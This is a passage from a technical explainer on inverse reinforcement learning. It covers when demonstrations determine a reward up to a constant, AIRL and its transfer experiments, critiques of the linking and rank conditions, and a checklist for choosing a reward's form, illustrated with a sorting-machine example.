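| R(s) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| R(s,a) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| R(s,a,s') | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The state-only form therefore reduces the ambiguity by only one number here, and in exchange it cannot represent the sorting task.

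In the last case in the list, Cao and colleagues' counterexample of alternating states, the recovered reward can lead to the wrong behaviour if the machine changes. Suppose the true reward is 1 in the left bin and 0 elsewhere, and the observer recovers a version with c = 1. The item states then have a reward of 1, the left bin −0.11 and the right bin −1.11. In the original machine, every policy has the same value as under the true reward, apart from a constant that depends on the start. Suppose a fault then makes "right" leave the item on the arm. An agent that maximises the recovered reward will hold the first item forever, for a return of 10, rather than keep pushing items left, for a return of 4.74, even though holding the item earns nothing under the true reward.

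### State-only rewards: whether only one fits

The observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when constant functions are the only functions v whose expected next value, within each state, is the same for every action. This equality across actions is the previous section's condition for fitting a shaping term into a state-only reward. If a state-only reward can include a shaping term that varies between states, the observer cannot tell whether the true reward contains it.

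In the earlier example, the robot can choose the office or the hall as its next location from either room, so v must be equal in both and only a constant remains free. If the robot chooses the office 71% of the time from both rooms, the office's reward is exactly 1 higher than the hall's.

Cao and colleagues also give a version of the condition that an observer can check on a map of the environment. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state. When every action has a deterministic result, a state-only reward that fits is unique up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The same holds for random results if each state has at least as many actions with independent next-state probabilities as possible next states.

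In the sorting machine, the bins are linked to each other and the item states are linked to each other, but no bin is linked to an item state. In a maze, walls can help create links because a robot that bumps into one stays in its cell. If the robot could also have reached the next cell, the two cells are linked, and such links can connect the whole maze.

### Learning a reward that transfers

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the case for state-only rewards into a practical method called AIRL. Like the adversarial methods described earlier, AIRL trains a discriminator, but it builds the discriminator's output from a score

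f(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where g and h are learned functions. The discriminator's output is exp(f) divided by exp(f) + π(a|s), where π is the agent's current policy. When training succeeds, the output is 1/2 everywhere, so f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. With λ = 1, certain results and a true reward on states, this logarithm is R(s) + γV(s') − V(s). If all states are linked, g must then be the true reward plus a constant, and h must be the value function plus a constant. The designer keeps g and discards h.

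Fu and colleagues also state two theorems about transfer when the true reward depends only on the state. If all states are linked and the method recovers a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour, that reward gives the right policy under any dynamics. Conversely, a reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must be state-only.

The latter claim is too strong as stated. Potential shaping of the true reward gives a transition reward that preserves the best policy under any dynamics. The example in the proof uses a state-action reward instead. An agent moves from S to A or B, then returns to S, and the true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B. A reward of 1 for the action that leads to A, and −1 for the action that leads to B, gives the same policy. If the two actions then swap effects, an agent with that reward goes to B every time. With a reward of 1 for arriving in A and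 −1 for arriving in B, it would still go to A. The theorem is still a valid warning about rewards that credit an action for the result it had before the dynamics changed.

### The experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for any action in one particular state. AIRL recovered the true reward when it learned a state-only reward, but a mixture of reward and value when it learned a state-action reward. When they changed the dynamics, the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, while the state-action reward led to behaviour only slightly better than random.

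In a maze task, the agent had to pass to the left of a wall during training and to the right of it in the test. Only a state-only reward learned with AIRL consistently led the agent to the goal. State-action rewards encouraged the agent to repeat the old route, which the wall now blocked.

In another test, they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The state-only reward led to a new gait, in which the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. The scores are averages over five runs:

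| Method | Score with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Earlier adversarial method, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Earlier adversarial method, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| Copying the expert's policy from the intact robot | −58.8 |

The state-only form was not enough by itself, because the earlier method failed with both forms. AIRL also scored well below training on the true reward.

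When the environment stayed the same, AIRL scored lower with a state-only reward than with a state-action reward on four tasks. The gap was largest on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where AIRL scored 891.9 with the state-only reward and 1,839.8 with the state-action reward, compared with 1,811.2 for the expert.

### Problems with the linking condition

Cao and colleagues object that Fu and colleagues do not say exactly what role the agent's choices play in the condition. On some readings, two states count as linked even if only chance decides between them. All states would then be linked in an environment with a single action and every transition possible, yet watching the agent would reveal nothing about the reward.

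The sorting machine shows the same problem in a less extreme form. Fu and colleagues suggest meeting the condition by letting every state sometimes lead back to itself. Suppose the machine freezes for one step with probability 0.1, whatever the agent does. All four states are now linked, because a red item can be followed by the same red item or by either bin, and a bin can be followed by the same bin or by an item of either colour. But the agent's choice still affects only which bin an item enters, so three numbers remain free as before. The requirement for enough independent actions excludes this case, because waiting is the only action in a bin and it has several possible results.

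Several later studies reported that rewards learned with AIRL transferred poorly. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the cause lies elsewhere. They replace the linking condition with a condition on P, the matrix of next-state probabilities under the expert's policy. By their account, the observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when P − I has rank n − 1, where I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states. Using random matrix theory, they show that large random environments almost always meet this condition. One singular value of P − I is 0, and the others approach 1 as n grows.

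The test does not provide the claimed guarantee. The proof averages over the expert's actions, which discards the information contained in the comparison between them. It then assumes that the learned and true rewards are equal, which is what it should prove. The sorting machine has four states and a matrix of rank 3, so it passes the test even though three numbers in its reward remain undetermined. Any environment in which the expert's policy can lead from every state to every other also passes, even if there is only one action.

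The conclusion still holds for random environments, but for a different reason. If each state has at least two actions and the dynamics have no special structure, only constant functions meet the condition that Cao and colleagues give. Sorting machines, mazes and robots have such structure, so we can infer little about them from the random case.

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues do not depend on the proof. The researchers learned rewards in mazes and on the four-legged robot, then trained new agents in changed versions of these environments. They compared PPO, a training algorithm that uses only fresh data from the current policy, with SAC, which reuses older data. When they learned the reward with PPO and trained the new agent with SAC, the agent performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward in all five pairs of environments. Rewards learned with SAC transferred badly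 whichever algorithm trained the new agent. Poor transfer can therefore come from the algorithm used to learn the reward, even when the form of the reward is suitable.

### When the true reward depends on actions

A state-only learner always returns some reward, even when none fits. Suppose 80% of items in the sorting machine are red and the expert sorts 90% of each colour correctly. The expert then pushes 74% of all items left. A state-only reward must give both colours the same odds of going left, so the best-fitting one makes the agent push 74% of each colour left, as if the expert preferred the left bin.

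This agent sorts 64% of items correctly, but it would sort only 36% correctly in another shop where 80% of items are blue. The expert would still sort 90% correctly there, so the 64% may overstate how well the agent imitates the expert.

If the demonstrations record the colour of each item in a bin, splitting the bins as before solves the problem. The observer then learns that "red in left" has a reward 2.44 higher than "red in right", and the reverse for blue items. After the rewiring, an agent with this reward pushes 90% of red items right. This is correct only if the expert cared where the items went. If the expert cared about the push itself, the reward has to include the action.

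When no state-only reward fits exactly, Cao and colleagues suggest that the observer choose the v that comes closest to satisfying the equations and put it into the formula for R(s,a). The resulting reward depends on actions as little as the behaviour allows, but it keeps the action dependence that a state-only learner would discard.

### Observing the agent under two conditions

The ambiguity arises because a single policy mixes immediate reward with the value of what comes next. Observing the same agent, with the same reward, under a different discount factor can separate them. In the sorting machine, with λ = 1, the log-odds of pushing an item left are

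[R(s,left) − R(s,right)] + γ [R(left bin) − R(right bin)],

where s is the item's colour. Suppose an agent pushes 71% of items left at γ = 0.9, so the log-odds are 0.9. If the share falls to 56% at γ = 0.25, the log-odds are 0.25, and the agent must be gaining from the left bin. If the share stays at 71%, the gain comes from the push.

Cao and colleagues proved that two policies identify a state-action reward up to a constant if they come from settings whose discount factors or dynamics differ enough. The settings differ enough if the shaping terms from a function w in the first can equal those from a function u in the second, for every state and action, only when w or u is constant. Matching the shaping terms gives one equation per state-action pair and two unknowns per state, so this condition usually holds when actions have varied effects.

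They tested this in a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. Their program first used one policy, for γ = 0.95, and found rewards that reproduced it almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. When they added a policy for γ = 0.25, six runs from different starting values all recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. With real data, the equations must also be insensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities, so two nearly equal discount factors would not help much.

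Observing the agent under two discount factors reduces the free numbers in the sorting machine from four to three, because it separates the reward for the push from the reward for the bin. The observer can still add any amount to the reward for both pushes of a red item, for both pushes of a blue item, or for waiting in either bin. Observing the agent before and after the rewiring has the same effect. To determine the remaining differences, the observer would need a machine in which the agent can influence which colour arrives or how long an item stays on the arm.

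A deadline can also provide the missing information. The agent's choices in the last step reflect only immediate rewards and any terminal reward, while its earlier choices also reflect later rewards. Extending a result by Kim and colleagues, Cao and colleagues show when the change in behaviour as the deadline approaches identifies a reward that stays the same over time, provided the observer knows the terminal reward. A run of d + 1 steps is long enough if actions have deterministic results, the start state can lead back to itself, and every state is within d steps of it.

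### What transfer requires

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask when every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the same behaviour in new environments. They prove that, for agents with entropy regularisation, this holds for all small changes in the dynamics and any change in safety limits exactly when the observer has recovered the reward up to a constant. To prove this, they find two slightly altered environments in which only the true reward, up to a constant, gives the right behaviour in both.

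Unrestricted state-action rewards therefore never have this guarantee if there is more than one state. A designer who expects only one particular change may not need a guarantee this strong. For example, if the wires are swapped, behaviour under a state-only reward depends only on the difference between the bins' rewards, which the observer knows.

The designer can restrict the reward to a weighted sum of known features instead of narrowing the list of inputs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test for whether this works: with no safety limits and independent features, the observer can recover the weights exactly as long as no combination of the features equals a shaping term. Suppose the reward for the sorting machine is w for each correct push and 0 otherwise. The observer can then infer w = 2.20 from the behaviour of the agent that sorts 90% correctly. If the designer adds a feature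 for the electricity that every push uses, the test fails, because a fixed penalty per push is a shaping term in this machine, where the agent has to push every item whatever the penalty.

Whether behaviour determines a reward up to shaping also depends on how the agent randomises. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare two agents that choose between actions with rewards of 0 and 2. The entropy-regularised agent takes the worse action 12% of the time, and an observer can infer the difference of 2 from that rate. The other agent gets a different bonus for spreading its choices and never takes the worse action, so the observer could assign that action any lower reward and still predict the same behaviour.

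Safety limits can also mislead the observer. If a rule allows the better action at most 75% of the time, the entropy-regularised agent takes it exactly 75% of the time. An observer unaware of the rule would infer a difference of log 3 ≈ 1.10 instead of 2. This estimate reproduces the behaviour while the rule applies, but predicts the wrong behaviour once the rule is lifted.

### Choosing the form of a learned reward

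1. Decide what the reward is for. If the agent will only ever act in the environment of the demonstrations, the remaining ambiguity does no harm, and R(s,a) is the safest choice because it can fit any policy.
2. If the reward has to transfer, ask what the expert could care about, and check that the demonstrations record it. Add missing information, such as an item's colour, to the state before choosing a form.
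3. Test whether a state-only reward fits. Look for states in which the actions have the same effects. If the expert's odds differ between them by more than sampling error, R(s) is wrong for these states.
4. If R(s) fits, check whether it is unique by solving for the functions v that have the same expected next value for every action. If only constants remain, use R(s). A good fit doesn't prove that the expert ignores actions, so this step still relies on the answer to step 2.
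5. If R(s) does not fit or is not unique, look for demonstrations under another discount factor, other dynamics or a deadline, or restrict the reward to a few features and run the test for shaping terms.
6. Use R(s,a,s') only if the result matters and the state cannot record it. Behaviour in one environment will not determine such a reward, so fix its dependence on s' in advance or learn it from people's comparisons of short runs.

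Several signs suggest that the wrong form of reward was chosen. If a state-only reward reproduces the expert much less well than a state-action reward in the original environment, the true reward probably depends on actions or on information missing from the state. If repeated training runs give the same policy but rewards that differ by more than a constant, the data do not determine the reward. If the agent repeats the expert's old actions after a change that makes them useless, the learned reward probably encodes the old dynamics.
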